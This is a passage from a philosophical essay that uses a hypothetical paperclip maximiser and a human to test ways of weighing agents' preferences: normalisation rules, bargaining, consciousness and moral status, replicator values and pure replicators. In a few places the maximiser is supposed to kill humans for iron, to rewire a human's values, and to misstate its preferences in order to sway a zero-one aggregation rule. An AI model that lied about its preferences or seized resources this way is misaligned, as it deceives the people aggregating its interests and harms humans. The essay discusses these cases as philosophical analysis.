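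Sen thought that we can judge the size of improvements by introspection. This gives a human some reason to resist Greaves's view, because someone may be sure that one holiday was only slightly better than another and still refuse to gamble on getting the better one. But if the maximiser has no inner life, it cannot introspect, so its choices between gambles may be the only measure of how large an improvement is for it.

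Greaves's reply is about how to measure what is good for each individual, which is what she takes Harsanyi's individual rankings to rank. The columns in the table show only what is good according to each agent, so if we put them straight into Harsanyi's sum, we assume that an agent is better off whenever it gets what it wants.

### Putting the utilities on one scale

If we cannot find out how the maximiser's utilities compare with the human's, we could try to treat the two agents symmetrically. The zero-one rule gives each agent's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. Both columns of the table already have this form, so we can add them. A gets 1 + 0 = 1 and B gets 0.05 + 1 = 1.05, so B ranks higher.

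Another method is to divide each agent's utilities by their standard deviation, which measures how far they typically lie from their average. The maximiser's utilities average 0.2625, and their standard deviation over the four futures is

√[(0.7375² + 0.2125² + 0.2625² + 0.2625²)/4] ≈ 0.426.

The standard deviation is 0.426 for the maximiser's utilities and 0.5 for the human's. Dividing each agent's utilities by their standard deviation gives A a total of 1/0.426 ≈ 2.35 and B a total of 0.05/0.426 + 1/0.5 ≈ 2.12, so A wins. The division stretches the maximiser's utilities more because all but one of them are close together, while the human's are all at one extreme or the other. This is equivalent to giving the maximiser a weight of about 1.17, which is above the 1.053 that A needs.

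The table shows the totals for these methods and two others. D gets 0 wherever it is included.

| How we scale each agent's utilities | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome 0, best outcome 1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.00 | B |
| Worst outcome 0, all outcomes add up to 1 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.50 | A |
| Divide by the standard deviation | 2.35 | 2.12 | 2.00 | A |
| Divide by the standard deviation, leaving out D | 2.17 | 2.23 | 2.12 | B |

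The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that if utilities only represent preferences, the zero-one rule is the only way to compare them. But Sen had pointed out in 1970 that giving the worst outcome 0 and making the utilities of all the outcomes add up to 1 is just as symmetrical. In the example, Sen's alternative makes A the winner.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, defend scaling by the standard deviation, or equivalently by its square, the variance. They are mainly interested in people who are unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also apply to comparisons between people. They want to give every theory an equal say. They reject the zero-one rule because of cases like Sophie's. She is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible outcome is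 ten billion lives of agony, and 1% confident in a theory that absolutely forbids lying. A murderer comes to the door, and she can save her family by lying. Under the zero-one rule, lying is as bad according to the absolute theory as ten billion lives of agony are according to utilitarianism, so Sophie must not lie, even if her confidence in the absolute theory were only 0.000001%.

The absolute theory gets so much influence because it puts every option at either the top or the bottom. The human in the table does the same, so the zero-one rule gives the human more influence than scaling by the standard deviation does.

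Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord also give two more formal arguments. The first measures a theory's say by its distance from the nearest theory that ranks all options equally, since such a theory would have no say. If we measure distance in the ordinary geometrical way, equal say means equal standard deviations. However, if we define distance by the gap between the best and worst options, the same argument supports the zero-one rule, and they admit that the ordinary definition is not obviously the right one. The second argument measures how much a theory gains, by its own standards, from a tiny increase in our confidence in it. Making these gains equal again leads to equal variances. If we count only how often the increase would change the decision, and ignore how much the change matters, we get a method that equalizes each theory's average gap between pairs of options.

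These arguments give some support to scaling by the standard deviation, but not to the verdict for A. If we leave D out, B wins, even though D would not have won and neither agent's preferences have changed. Scaling the utilities separately for each pair of futures gives inconsistent results. A ties with both B and C, because the agents have opposite preferences of equal size after scaling, yet B beats C. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord prove that every method that rescales utilities for each separate decision can even produce cycles. They therefore recommend scaling over all the choices the decision-maker might face, weighted by how likely each was at the outset. They accept that we would often have very little idea how to do this calculation. For the maximiser and the human, we would need to know how much each cares about every future they might have had to choose between, of which the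 four in the table are a tiny sample.

According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every method of this general kind can be swayed by irrelevant options and can give agents a reason to lie, unless it lets one agent decide everything. For example, if we use the zero-one rule and the maximiser pretends not to care about the factories in B, then A, B and C all get 1. If we break the tie at random, the maximiser has a one in three chance of getting A.

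Bargaining theory offers a way to avoid comparing units. John Nash proposed choosing the outcome with the highest product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If they get D without one, the product is 1 × 0 = 0 for A, 0.05 × 1 = 0.05 for B, and 0 for C. B has the highest product, and doubling or halving either column would not change that. But if the agents can also agree on gambles, the highest product comes from a gamble with about a 47% chance of A and a 53% chance of B. The result also depends on what each agent could get without an agreement. A maximiser strong enough to take everything would get A anyway, so it has no reason to bargain. Because the settlement depends on who could win a fight, it is not impartial in any of the senses people usually want.

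### Whether an unconscious maximiser has a claim

So far we have assumed that the maximiser's utilities belong in the sum. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers asks whether beings without consciousness matter for their own sake. He imagines philosophical zombies, which are as much like humans as possible but have no experiences. If a runaway trolley will kill either one conscious human or five zombies, he thinks we should save the human. He is much less sure about a choice between one conscious chicken and a planet of humanoid zombies. He leans towards thinking the zombies don't matter, but in practice he would kill the chicken, because being wrong about the zombies would be a moral disaster.

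Chalmers is willing to grant that zombies have desires. He suggests, though he calls this speculative, that satisfying a desire has value only for a conscious being, because nothing is meaningful to a being without experiences. If he is right, an unconscious maximiser has a utility function but no claim to have it satisfied. A preference utilitarian who is unsure about this could multiply the maximiser's weight by the probability that it has a claim. Even if we scale by the standard deviation over the four futures, A would beat B only if that probability is about 90% or more.

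A conscious maximiser might still feel no pleasure or pain. Singer holds that a being that can't suffer or enjoy things has no interests, so on his view this maximiser would have no claim to be counted either. Chalmers disagrees. He imagines "Vulcans", conscious beings who think and pursue goals such as advancing science but feel neither joy nor suffering, and he says it would be monstrous to kill one to save an hour's drive.

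It is hard to disagree with Chalmers about the Vulcans, but they believe their goals are important, whereas the maximiser may want paperclips without believing that paperclips are important. The maximiser may be more like a man the philosopher Warren Quinn described, who has a brute urge to turn on every radio he sees and no further reason for doing so. Chalmers says this man's desire gives him some reason to turn on radios, though perhaps not an especially good one. It may therefore be wrong to destroy a conscious maximiser for no reason, even if its wish for more paperclips counts for little.

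### Which preferences count

Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a serious illness, feeling sympathy, and strongly wanting them to be cured. The two never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing about it. His desire is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that his life has gone better. Some philosophers therefore count only desires about one's own life. This restriction would remove most of the maximiser's claim, because paperclips in another galaxy are not part of its life, just as the stranger's recovery is not part of Parfit's.

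Baron (1996), in *Norm-endorsement utilitarianism and the nature of utility*, argues for counting a wider range of goals. People pay lawyers to make sure others carry out their wishes after they die, and pay detectives to find out about a spouse's affair when the answer can only make them unhappy. Since they care about things they will never experience, they have reason to support a rule that protects such goals. Baron also counts goals of the dead if they held them unconditionally, as a parent might want their children to do well whatever happens to the parent.

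Baron's rule would help the maximiser's victims more than it would help the maximiser. The table contains only one human. If we add a second with the same preferences, B beats A, the outcome in which the maximiser killed everyone, by about 4.12 to 2.35, even when we scale by the standard deviation. In any realistic version of the story, then, counting every agent equally would rank A below B. But the same rule would favour a maximiser that made enough copies of itself, if each copy counted as a separate agent.

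Counting preferences also requires a view about whether it is good to satisfy them. Christoph Fehige has argued that having a satisfied preference is no better than having no preference, while having a frustrated one is worse. If we count only frustration, and only in those who are alive in each future, A and D are equally good as long as the maximiser in A is content. B is worse than both, because the maximiser there gets very little of what it wants. C is worse than both as well, since any human settlement will contain some unfulfilled wishes. Few people will accept that an empty universe is better than a happy settlement where someone occasionally misses a train. But if satisfying a preference adds value, the maximiser's satisfaction is a reason to prefer A to D. (Whether this also holds for preferences that an outcome itself creates is a further problem.)

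In a 1977 essay, Harsanyi excluded preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He thought that utilitarians are concerned with others' preferences out of general goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot require us to help him hurt another. A sadist remains a member of the moral community, but the hostile part of his personality is excluded from it. Gibbard's Caligula would therefore lose most of his influence on the sum. The maximiser would lose none, because it kills people only for their iron and doesn't want them to suffer. The exclusion also means that Harsanyi is no longer counting preferences just because someone has them. If Caligula is the only one who cares whether a prisoner suffers, say because the prisoner is unconscious and will never know, the Pareto condition would normally favour Caligula's choice, but Harsanyi's exclusion removes the preference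 that supports it.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined utility monsters, who gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Their claims would be hard to exclude on the grounds of hostility, and a utilitarian seems bound to give them everything. A paperclip maximiser might be a utility monster if it cared about each paperclip more than any human cares about staying alive.

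Scaling would prevent a single monster from outweighing everyone else, since under the zero-one rule the difference between its best and worst outcomes counts for no more than anyone else's. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord mention this as a possible motive for such methods. They distinguish it from the claims that the monster's preferences are no stronger than other people's and that there is no fact about how their strengths compare. If there is no such fact, scaling gives us a fair rule where we would otherwise have none. But if the monster really does have more at stake, scaling ignores part of that stake. A hedonist would make the same objection to scaling down the suffering of a patient in far more pain than anyone else on the ward.

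### Whether equal weight is neutral

A realist may object that preference utilitarians still take a moral position. "Everyone's preferences count equally" is a moral claim, and an evaluator who accepts it judges the four futures by that claim as well as by what the agents want.

Hare tried to derive the equal weighting of preferences from the meaning of "ought". He held that "ought" expresses a universal prescription, which cannot mention particular individuals. But such a prescription can mention kinds of individuals, so "Give conscious agents' preferences twice the weight" qualifies. Hare would answer that anyone who fully understood an unconscious agent's preference would acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen if they were that agent. But it seems possible to understand exactly what Caligula wants without wanting him to get it, even when imagining that one is Caligula.

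The mathematical arguments assume equality. Greaves notes that other theorists have tried to derive an unweighted version of Harsanyi's sum by adding an axiom of anonymity, under which it makes no difference which agent has which level of welfare. Harsanyi stipulates that his observer has an equal chance of being each individual. Baron rejects the appeal to ignorance altogether. He says that we do know who we are, so an argument about what would be in our interest if we didn't know gives us no self-interested reason to agree.

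Baron's own approach is to ask which norms people would endorse if they had no moral commitments but still had ordinary goals, including concern for others. Suppose you persuade someone to do an extra amount of good, G, for you and for each of N other people. If you care about each of the others a fraction a as much as you care about yourself, the value of this to you is

G + aGN.

When N is large, even a small value of a makes the second term large, so people who care a little about many others have a strong reason to endorse norms that help everyone. Baron acknowledges that this doesn't show that everyone should count equally, and says that equal consideration needs a separate defence. For a paperclip maximiser that cares about nobody, a is 0. It might endorse a norm if doing so would produce more paperclips, but Baron thinks rational self-interest cannot motivate anyone to follow a norm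 that requires pure self-sacrifice.

The realist is therefore right that equal weight is a substantive claim. Preference utilitarians can accept this and still defend equal weight. A realist among them can agree with Sidgwick that it is self-evident, and an antirealist can say that it expresses a concern for fairness. They can also ask anyone who wants unequal weights to name a difference between the agents that justifies them. Not being human is a poor justification if an animal's pain matters, but not being conscious may be a good one.

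They cannot claim that their standard is neutral between the maximiser and the human. Letting the two agents choose the standard wouldn't make it neutral either. With only these four futures to consider, the maximiser would vote to scale by the standard deviation, the human would vote for the zero-one rule, and someone would still have to decide how to count their votes.

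## Judging from the standpoint of replicators

The views covered so far involve judging outcomes from some agent's standpoint, or by a standard meant to apply to all agents. Biologists often write as if genes also had a standpoint, and some philosophers have looked for a standard of value in evolution itself. If evolution favours whatever copies itself best, perhaps a good utility function is one that leaves many copies of itself.

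### What genes "want"

Richard Dawkins made the gene's-eye view famous in *The Selfish Gene* (1976), building on work by George Williams and W. D. Hamilton. A replicator is anything, such as a gene, that exists in copies and whose features affect how many more copies there will be. Individual animals die, but a gene can survive through its copies for millions of years. Dawkins therefore suggests explaining an inherited trait by asking which genes it helps to spread.

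Suppose a gene makes an animal give up c offspring of its own so that its full sibling can have b more. The sibling has a one in two chance of having inherited the same gene, so the gene becomes more common if b/2 is greater than c. Genes have no preferences, even about their own survival. Dawkins still allows us to say that the gene "wants" its copy in the sibling to survive, as long as we can translate this back into the biological claim that genes with this effect became more common than their rivals.

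The philosopher Mary Midgley (1979) objected that Dawkins entertained the idea of ordinary egoism in animals as well as a "metaphysical" selfishness in genes. Dawkins replied that he had defined selfishness by its effects on chances of survival, not by motives. This definition meets the objection if everyone keeps to it. A gene that is selfish in this sense can make an animal generous, as the gene for helping siblings does, so the selfishness of genes doesn't show whether people are selfish or ought to be. Dawkins said he was not recommending a morality based on evolution, and he ended the first edition of The Selfish Gene by saying that people can rebel against their replicators.

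### From copying to value

Someone who appeals to the standpoint of replicators may be claiming that copying is impartially good, that it is good according to some agent, or only that selection acts as if it maximised copying.

Selection can favour the variant that does better than its rivals at every step and still leave the whole population producing fewer offspring than it did at the start. Suppose that each tree in a forest of short trees leaves 10 seeds, and that a taller variant leaves 12 because it gets more light. The tall variant spreads until the whole forest is tall. Every tree now uses extra wood for its trunk but gets no more light than its neighbours, so each leaves only 8 seeds.

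Copying is good according to an agent only if the agent's utility function ranks copies highly. Selection does not usually produce such agents. According to the forum post *Contra hard moral anti-realism*, evolution made people "adaptation-executers" rather than fitness-maximisers. They like sugar and sex, which helped their ancestors reproduce, but they also use sweeteners and contraception. A man who wanted as many copies of his genes as possible would be much more eager to donate to sperm banks than most men are.

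An engineer might still build an agent that wanted only copies. Copying would then be good according to that agent, just as A is good according to the maximiser. To conclude that copying is impartially good, we would need a further premise, such as that copies are worth having no matter who wants them, or that every agent's preferences count.

Felis, in *Evolved Value and the Foundations of Ethical Theory*, tries to get from biology to ethics through what is good for an organism. He holds that intrinsic value for a creature consists in benefits to its fitness. Kin selection and reciprocal altruism extend this to some other creatures, and he thinks cultural selection extends it, in a certain respect, to every human being. He recognizes that the step from facts to values is hard. Humans and other social animals seem to have evolved a dislike of unfair treatment, but he says this does nothing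 to establish that fairness is good.

A similar doubt applies to his own starting point. A mule is sterile, so unless it can help its relatives breed, nothing that happens to it affects its fitness, yet a broken leg is still bad for it.

### Whether evolution has a moral direction

Herbert Spencer, the philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought that evolution led towards better conduct. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), he considered conduct more evolved when it better served long and full lives, including those of a creature's offspring and fellows. He expected warlike societies to give way to industrial ones whose members could pursue their own ends without injuring each other, and he thought that conduct gained moral authority as it came to suit co-operation and mutual aid. He did not value copying for its own sake, and did not think the conduct of bacteria was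 more evolved than that of people, even though bacteria multiply far faster.

Moore replied in *Principia Ethica* that the theory of evolution can show only that some conduct is more evolved, not that it is better. He accused people who equate the two of the naturalistic fallacy, which is to identify goodness with a natural property. But he noticed that Spencer also seemed to call conduct good because it produced more pleasure than pain. On that view, being more evolved is at most a sign of being better, and a reliable one only if more evolved conduct is always, on the whole, more pleasant. Moore thought this would be extremely difficult to prove.

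Spencer argued that animals that enjoyed what harmed them and disliked what kept them alive would have died out, so pleasure should go with useful acts and pain with harmful ones. This plausibly explains why food tastes better than things animals can't eat. But the argument is only about which of two states feels better, and both could feel bad. An animal that went from severe pain to mild pain whenever it ate would eat just as reliably as one that enjoyed its food.

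Thomas Henry Huxley, in *Evolution and Ethics*, blamed part of the confusion on the word "fittest", which sounds like "best". He pointed out that if our hemisphere cooled enough, the fittest plants might be lichens and microscopic algae. Evolution produced our immoral feelings as well as our moral ones, so the thief and the murderer "follow nature just as much as the philanthropist". Huxley concluded that a society makes moral progress by fighting natural selection rather than imitating it.

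Huxley's argument works against anyone who infers that something is good from the fact that selection favoured it, but it doesn't explain how we know what is good. He thought that learning how we came to find things beautiful or ugly would leave those intuitions as strong as before. Street's Darwinian argument, by contrast, gives realists a reason to trust their intuitions about value less.

Leslie Stephen had a more practical worry in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence*. He feared that human morality "may get the worst of it" if it has to fight the process that produced it for as long as the world lasts.

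### Minds that care only about copying

Gómez-Emilsson (2017), a consciousness researcher at the Qualia Research Institute, describes a similar struggle in *The Universal Plot* and thinks that genetic and digital technology could decide it. He divides minds into those that care how experiences feel and those he calls pure replicators. A pure replicator is indifferent to the valence of its own and others' conscious states, meaning how good or bad they feel. It spends all its energy and resources on surviving and reproducing, even if this means continuous suffering.

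Unlike a gene, a pure replicator is an agent with a goal, so copying is good by its own standard. Gómez-Emilsson blurs this difference when he remarks that our genes are presumably pure replicators too. A gene also has no conscious states to be indifferent to. A paperclip maximiser is not a pure replicator either. It cares just as little about how anyone feels, but it wants copies of itself only if they help it make paperclips.

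He presents the conflict between consciousness and pure replicators as the most advanced of four ways of thinking about ethics. The others see a battle between good and evil, a balance between good and evil, or people who are never evil by nature and differ only in such things as knowledge and self-control. His own rests on seven assumptions:

| Assumption | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Consciousness realism | Experiences are as real as the mass of an electron |
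| Qualia formalism | Mathematics can in principle describe an experience |
| Valence structuralism | How good an experience feels depends on its structure |
| The pleasure principle | Pleasure and pain motivate people even when they think something else does |
| Physicalism | The laws of physics fully describe what causes what |
| Open individualism | We are all, in some sense, one consciousness |
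| Universal Darwinism | Natural selection works at every level of organisation |

Gómez-Emilsson doesn't defend these assumptions one at a time, because he thinks they support each other and only make sense as a set. His argument about competition needs only some of them. Open individualism, for example, matters mainly because people who feel that they are all one may co-operate better. He says its truth matters less here than people's ability to experience it as true. The pleasure principle has to be a claim about creatures like us, because a pure replicator's choices don't depend on pleasure and pain in this way.

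### Why competition might remove concern for feelings

Suppose that an intelligence needs a system, such as a brain or a computer, to turn inputs into outputs. Gómez-Emilsson writes e(o | i, s, c) for how efficiently system s produces output o from input i under physical constraints c, such as temperature and the materials available. He writes v(s | i) for the system's valence when it receives that input. If input i has probability P(i), the intelligence chooses the system with the highest value of

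E[U] = Σᵢ P(i) · U(e(o | i, s, c), v(s | i)).

An intelligence is altruistic, in his sense, if U goes up when v does. For a pure replicator, U depends only on e.

In the simplest altruistic case, utility is the sum of efficiency and valence, U = e + v. Suppose two systems respond in the same way to every input, but one is painful, with an efficiency of 10 and a valence of −4, and the other is pleasant, with an efficiency of 9 and a valence of 3. The altruist chooses the pleasant system because its utility is 12, compared with 6 for the painful one. A pure replicator counts only efficiency, so it chooses the painful system.

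Suppose that efficiency determines growth, so that pure replicators increase by 10% in each generation and altruists by 9%. If the population starts with one pure replicator for every thousand altruists, the two groups are equal in size after about 756 generations. After about 1,260, pure replicators make up 99% of the total. No agent has to abandon its values for this to happen, because the agents who care about v become a smaller share of the population as both groups grow.

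The argument depends on Gómez-Emilsson's stated condition that "the chances of reproducing do not depend on their altruism". If greater trust among altruists adds two percentage points to their growth, bringing it to 11%, the result reverses. He mentions some encouraging facts of this kind, that much of the economy already consists of selling pleasant experiences and that happy people tend to be more motivated and productive.

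He doubts that such advantages would last. If one environment rewards altruism and a very similar one does not, the second might produce agents so much more efficient that they could invade the first and destroy whatever provides the reward. He therefore hopes to find environments where the reward is built in, so that similar environments without it cannot exist, or do not last long enough for non-altruistic agents to evolve.

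Altruists could also plan ahead. In an essay that Gómez-Emilsson cites, Carl Shulman argues that spreading happiness to the stars is little harder than just spreading. An agent that wants as much happiness as possible has a reason to expand as efficiently as it can while it has rivals, and to use its resources for happiness afterwards. It would then grow as fast as a pure replicator until the competition ended. The growth rates above assume that altruists always choose the kinder system now, no matter what they lose later. But a patient altruist might have to use painful systems while it competed, and if the competition never ended, it could never safely stop using them.

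Competition also has no effect on concern for valence unless the concern changes what an agent does. If the most efficient system is also the most pleasant one, altruists and pure replicators choose the same system, and neither group outgrows the other.

### The best case and the worst case

How bad a world of pure replicators would be therefore depends on which systems are the most efficient. In Gómez-Emilsson's best case, only differences between pleasant states are useful for computation. The most successful pure replicators would then fill the universe with bliss without caring about it. He says this, if true, would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. In his worst case, only differences between painful states are useful, and in the long run everything would be either unconscious or in pain. He thinks it more likely that both pleasure and pain would be useful for some tasks.

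Spencer hoped that more evolved conduct is more pleasant. That would be true in the best case and completely false in the worst, and the evidence doesn't settle which is closer to the truth. Pleasure and pain were useful to animals, but evolution could only build on existing brains. Engineers would have many more designs to choose from, and a fully optimised mind might not need consciousness at all.

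The answer also depends on what makes a system conscious. Functionalists think that a system's algorithms determine its experiences, and therefore that two machines running the same algorithms have the same valence. Gómez-Emilsson prefers the view that experience is the intrinsic nature of physical stuff, which allows two such machines to have different experiences. He adds that conscious states must do some of the brain's computing, since otherwise it would be luck that our brains are made of the right stuff. He discusses David Pearce's proposal that they do this computing through quantum coherence, but admits that the proposal looks extremely unlikely.

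Nick Bostrom described a similar danger in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), which Gómez-Emilsson lists among earlier work. Bostrom imagined people who have copied their minds into computers and can edit them. In one scenario, they improve their performance by handing over more and more of their thinking to standard modules, until nothing conscious is left. In another, humour, love, games, art and friendship disappear because agents that devote no resources to them do better. Bostrom asked why we should expect activities that were adaptive for our ancestors to remain so. Art and humour may have helped our ancestors show off their abilities, for instance, but future agents might have more efficient ways to demonstrate theirs.

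Agents who value such activities cannot protect themselves just by agreeing to continue them, because agents outside the agreement would outcompete them. Bostrom's solution is a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could change the rules of competition in their favour. Gómez-Emilsson similarly expects pure replicators to win by default unless someone creates a singleton early. But the two would count different things as losses. Bostrom would regret losing friendship and art as well as consciousness, while Gómez-Emilsson measures the loss by valence, so a world without friendship or art could be excellent if it felt good enough.

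### What the verdict against pure replicators depends on

None of this shows that pure replicators are bad. The argument about competition is a prediction about what will become common, and a pure replicator could accept and welcome that prediction. Gómez-Emilsson calls pure replicators "valueless patterns" because he thinks conscious experiences have intrinsic value and copies do not. Without that assumption, a pure replicator's preference for copies has the same standing as our preference for happiness, and his readers, whom he calls "Team Consciousness", are just one side in a conflict.

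To call the replicator's ranking mistaken, he needs valence realism, the view that good feelings are impartially good and bad feelings impartially bad. His seven assumptions do not supply it. If valence has a mathematical structure, there may be an objective fact about how good an experience feels, but a pure replicator could measure this perfectly and still ask why anyone ought to produce more good feelings. To compare whole futures by valence alone, he also needs the claim that nothing else matters in itself.

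The main argument for valence realism is Sinhababu's appeal to introspection. He argues that we can tell pleasure is good in the same way that we can tell a lemon's yellow is bright when we see it. Sharon Hewitt Rawlette similarly argues that pain and pleasure are normative in themselves. *Contra hard moral anti-realism* appeals to the same kind of experience in reply to someone who said you can't find values in reality. Its author would bet $2,000 against $1 that a person being waterboarded would want it to stop within three minutes.

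The author would probably win the bet that a victim will want the suffering to stop, but this is a bet about what people want, and an antirealist would predict the same. The author adds that if you seem to value something other than feelings for its own sake, either you really value it as a means to better feelings or a nonsentient process has altered your values at some point. But natural selection, which is a nonsentient process, also shaped our attitudes to pleasure and pain. If this history casts doubt on valuing truth, it also casts doubt on valuing pleasure, unless introspection has already shown that pleasure is different.

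Sinhababu argues that people disagree so widely about morality that most of the ways they form moral beliefs must be unreliable. He thinks introspection on pleasure is the only reliable one left, so we should believe only that pleasure is good and whatever follows from that. Defenders of hedonism can also point to extreme suffering. It is hard to name anything that would make up for every creature being in constant agony, and a world of tables and rocks that nobody ever experiences seems not to matter at all.

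Lukas Gloor, an antirealist who has written a series of essays on metaethics, thinks "pleasure is good" can mean two things. The first is that pleasure is unobjectionable, other things being equal, and that we often come to want it, which hardly anyone disputes. The second is that we ought to maximise pleasure, that more is always better, and that no experience without pleasure is desirable in itself. Introspection can reveal what pleasure feels like, but Gloor doesn't see how it could reveal how we should treat pleasure in every part of our lives.

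Gloor gives himself as an example. He would prefer a short, easy life to millions of happy years that required a great deal of hard work first, provided nobody else was affected. He doesn't think pleasure feels different to him than to hedonists. He also imagines two lovers who promised to spend their lives looking for each other but gave up after ten years, each believing the other was dead. They are a few kilometres apart, in queues for machines that will give each of them a perfect but virtual reunion. A hedonist has no reason to tell them unless it would improve how somebody feels. Many people would tell them, and Gloor thinks they need not be making a mistake.

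A realist can reply that people who reject hedonism are mistaken, since realism doesn't imply that everyone will see the truth. But then the realist has to explain the mistake. Many of hedonism's critics are careful philosophers, and it isn't convincing to say that they have never felt much pleasure or cannot tell ends from means. Gloor suspects that hedonists treat their own attitude to pleasure as part of the pleasure itself. He also argues that Sinhababu's case for hedonism is circular in practice, because it gives us a reason to accept hedonism only if we already believe there are moral truths we can know.

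Following Hare, Gloor also questions more generally what difference objective value would make. People pursue what already motivates them, and would do so whether or not it was objectively valuable. This is less persuasive, because many realists never claimed that objective value causes people's behavior. His doubts about consciousness are stronger. If an experience is inseparable from our tendencies to seek or avoid it, there may be no separate quality of goodness for introspection to find.

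His objections are strongest against the claim that only valence matters. They are weaker against the claim that agony is impartially bad, since someone can care about truth or reunions and still think that everyone has reason to prevent torture. If agony is impartially bad, that would be enough to condemn Gómez-Emilsson's worst case, but it would not show that anything is wrong with a universe of unconscious replicators, which contains no agony. To call that universe a loss, we have to say that the experiences missing from it would have been good.

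### Pure replicators in bliss

Suppose the best case comes true, and pure replicators displace everyone else, fill the universe with copies, and feel wonderful all the time because blissful minds happen to be the most efficient. Even then, they would give up their bliss at once for a slightly better way to reproduce.

A valence realist who thinks that only valence matters must judge this universe better than C if it contains enough happiness, just as a hedonist would judge an A that the maximiser enjoys. The replicators' indifference makes them dangerous, because they would have filled the universe with pain if pain had been more efficient, but it doesn't make the bliss less valuable. So Gómez-Emilsson has no objection to the final state of a world run by pure replicators if they are happy.

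People who share Bostrom's longer list of goods can welcome the bliss and still regret the absence of friendship, art and love. Whether they prefer this universe to C depends on how much bliss they think would make up for that absence. An antirealist can prefer either universe, depending on what they care about. Gloor could agree that there is nothing wrong with the replicators' pleasure but deny that anyone has to make way for it.

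If the replicators want only to make copies and are truly indifferent to how they feel, their preferences are satisfied equally well in agony and in bliss. A preference utilitarian would then have to rank the two universes equally, which seems absurd. The preference utilitarian might reply that a creature in agony always has some wish for it to stop. If so, a pure replicator in agony is not wholly indifferent to its feelings, although it never acts on them.

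Someone who thinks that copying is the only impartial good cannot give this reply. On their view, neither bliss nor agony affects how good a universe is, so a universe of replicators in agony is better than a universe of replicators in bliss if the first contains one more copy.

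## When the outcome creates the agent who approves of it

An outcome can produce its own supporters. Suppose the maximiser turns nearly everything into paperclips, then uses the last of the iron to build a million minds that love paperclips. Or suppose it spares the human and rewires her brain until she loves paperclips too. In either case, everyone alive in A would rank A first.

The same thing happens on a smaller scale whenever a choice changes the values of the person who makes it. Suppose someone can either stay as they are or change, and they score the two options like this:

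| Option | Score by their present values | Score by the values they would have after changing |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 1 |
| Change | 2 | 9 |

If the agent stays, they keep their present values and are glad they stayed, because staying scores 10 on those values and changing scores 2. If they change, they are glad they changed, because on their new values changing scores 9 and staying scores 1. The agent would endorse either outcome once in it, so their endorsement is not a reason to choose one over the other.

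Each column has its own unit, as the maximiser's and the human's did, so comparing the 10 with the 9 is meaningless and doesn't show that staying is slightly better. Adding the columns doesn't help either. Each option totals 11 as the numbers stand, but changing either unit breaks the tie.

### Created cravings and sour grapes

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines offering to inject you with an addictive drug. You would wake every morning with a very strong desire for another dose. The desire would become painful only if you left it unsatisfied for an hour, and the doses would give you no pleasure. Parfit would also give you a lifetime supply of the drug.

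Over forty years, you would satisfy about 14,600 strong desires you would not otherwise have had. If satisfying more desires makes a life better, and strong desires count for more, the injection would do you a lot of good, but hardly anyone would want it. Parfit suggests that a defender of the desire theory should count only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a large part of one. Most people would prefer a life without the addiction, even if they knew they would never run out of the drug.

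This works as long as the addict keeps that global preference. But a second injection could make him prefer the addict's life as a whole, and both injections would then fit his global preferences. To keep objecting, we would have to give more weight to what he wanted before the injections, or find something wrong with them that doesn't depend on what he wants.

Preference utilitarians who follow Fehige in counting only frustrated desires can say that the addict gains nothing from his 14,600 doses and that the contentment of the maximiser's million minds does not make A better.

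People can also come to want only what they can get. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so if we count only what he wants now, he loses nothing by going without. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and distinguished them from preferences formed through deliberate self-discipline or learning. Someone who moves to a city and comes to prefer it may have learned what city life is like, in which case the preference should survive a move back to the country. If it reverses as soon as they return, they probably just prefer wherever they live.

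Sen worried that people who have been poor for a long time learn to be content with very little, so that their contentment hides how badly off they are. Wells (2013) explains in *Reasoning about Development* that Sen instead proposed assessing people's freedom to achieve the kinds of lives they have reason to value, which includes things like having enough to eat. A hungry person's contentment doesn't affect whether they have enough to eat. But someone has to decide what people have reason to value, and circumstances have shaped that person's preferences too.

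### "I'll be glad I did it"

A parent's love can also make someone approve of a choice that they should not have made, though it does not look like a defect, as a craving for a drug and a fox's change of mind do. Elizabeth Harman's *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* (2009) begins with an everyday case in which she is deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that she will be glad tomorrow if she works and concludes that she should work, which seems perfectly sensible.

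She then considers parents who can give their deaf baby, Stevie, an implant that would let him hear. If they don't, deafness will shape his character, interests and friendships, and they will love the man he becomes and be glad they did not make him into someone very different. Should they therefore leave him deaf? A fourteen-year-old could use the same reasoning to conclude that she should have a baby now, because she will love the child and be glad it exists. A lazy person who likes to challenge authority could use it to conclude that they should join the army reserves, because the army would teach them to value toughness and obedience.

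Harman sets aside cases where the later gladness would be unreasonable or based on misleading evidence. For example, a drug might make someone ruin their life and delight in every step. The parents, by contrast, understand their situation, and it is reasonable for them to love their son as he is.

She thinks the reasoning depends on a principle she calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if you reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference for something later, and to be no worse at judging the facts or values then than you are now, you should already prefer it. Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs, because it seems right to trust a future self who knows at least as much as you do, just as you would trust an expert.

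Harman argues that preferences differ from beliefs. Beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same, but what we can reasonably prefer depends partly on whom we love, which changes. Once the girl has a child, she can admit that it would have been better to wait and still reasonably prefer that this child exists. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she can't use the same justification.

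Some deaf adults argue more generally that nobody should cure deaf babies, because they themselves are reasonably glad that nobody cured them as babies. Harman replies that we can value deaf adults as they are and still choose differently for a baby whom deafness has not yet shaped. She also claims that it is considerably worse to be deaf than to hear. She acknowledges that this claim is controversial, but she doesn't need it to show that the argument fails.

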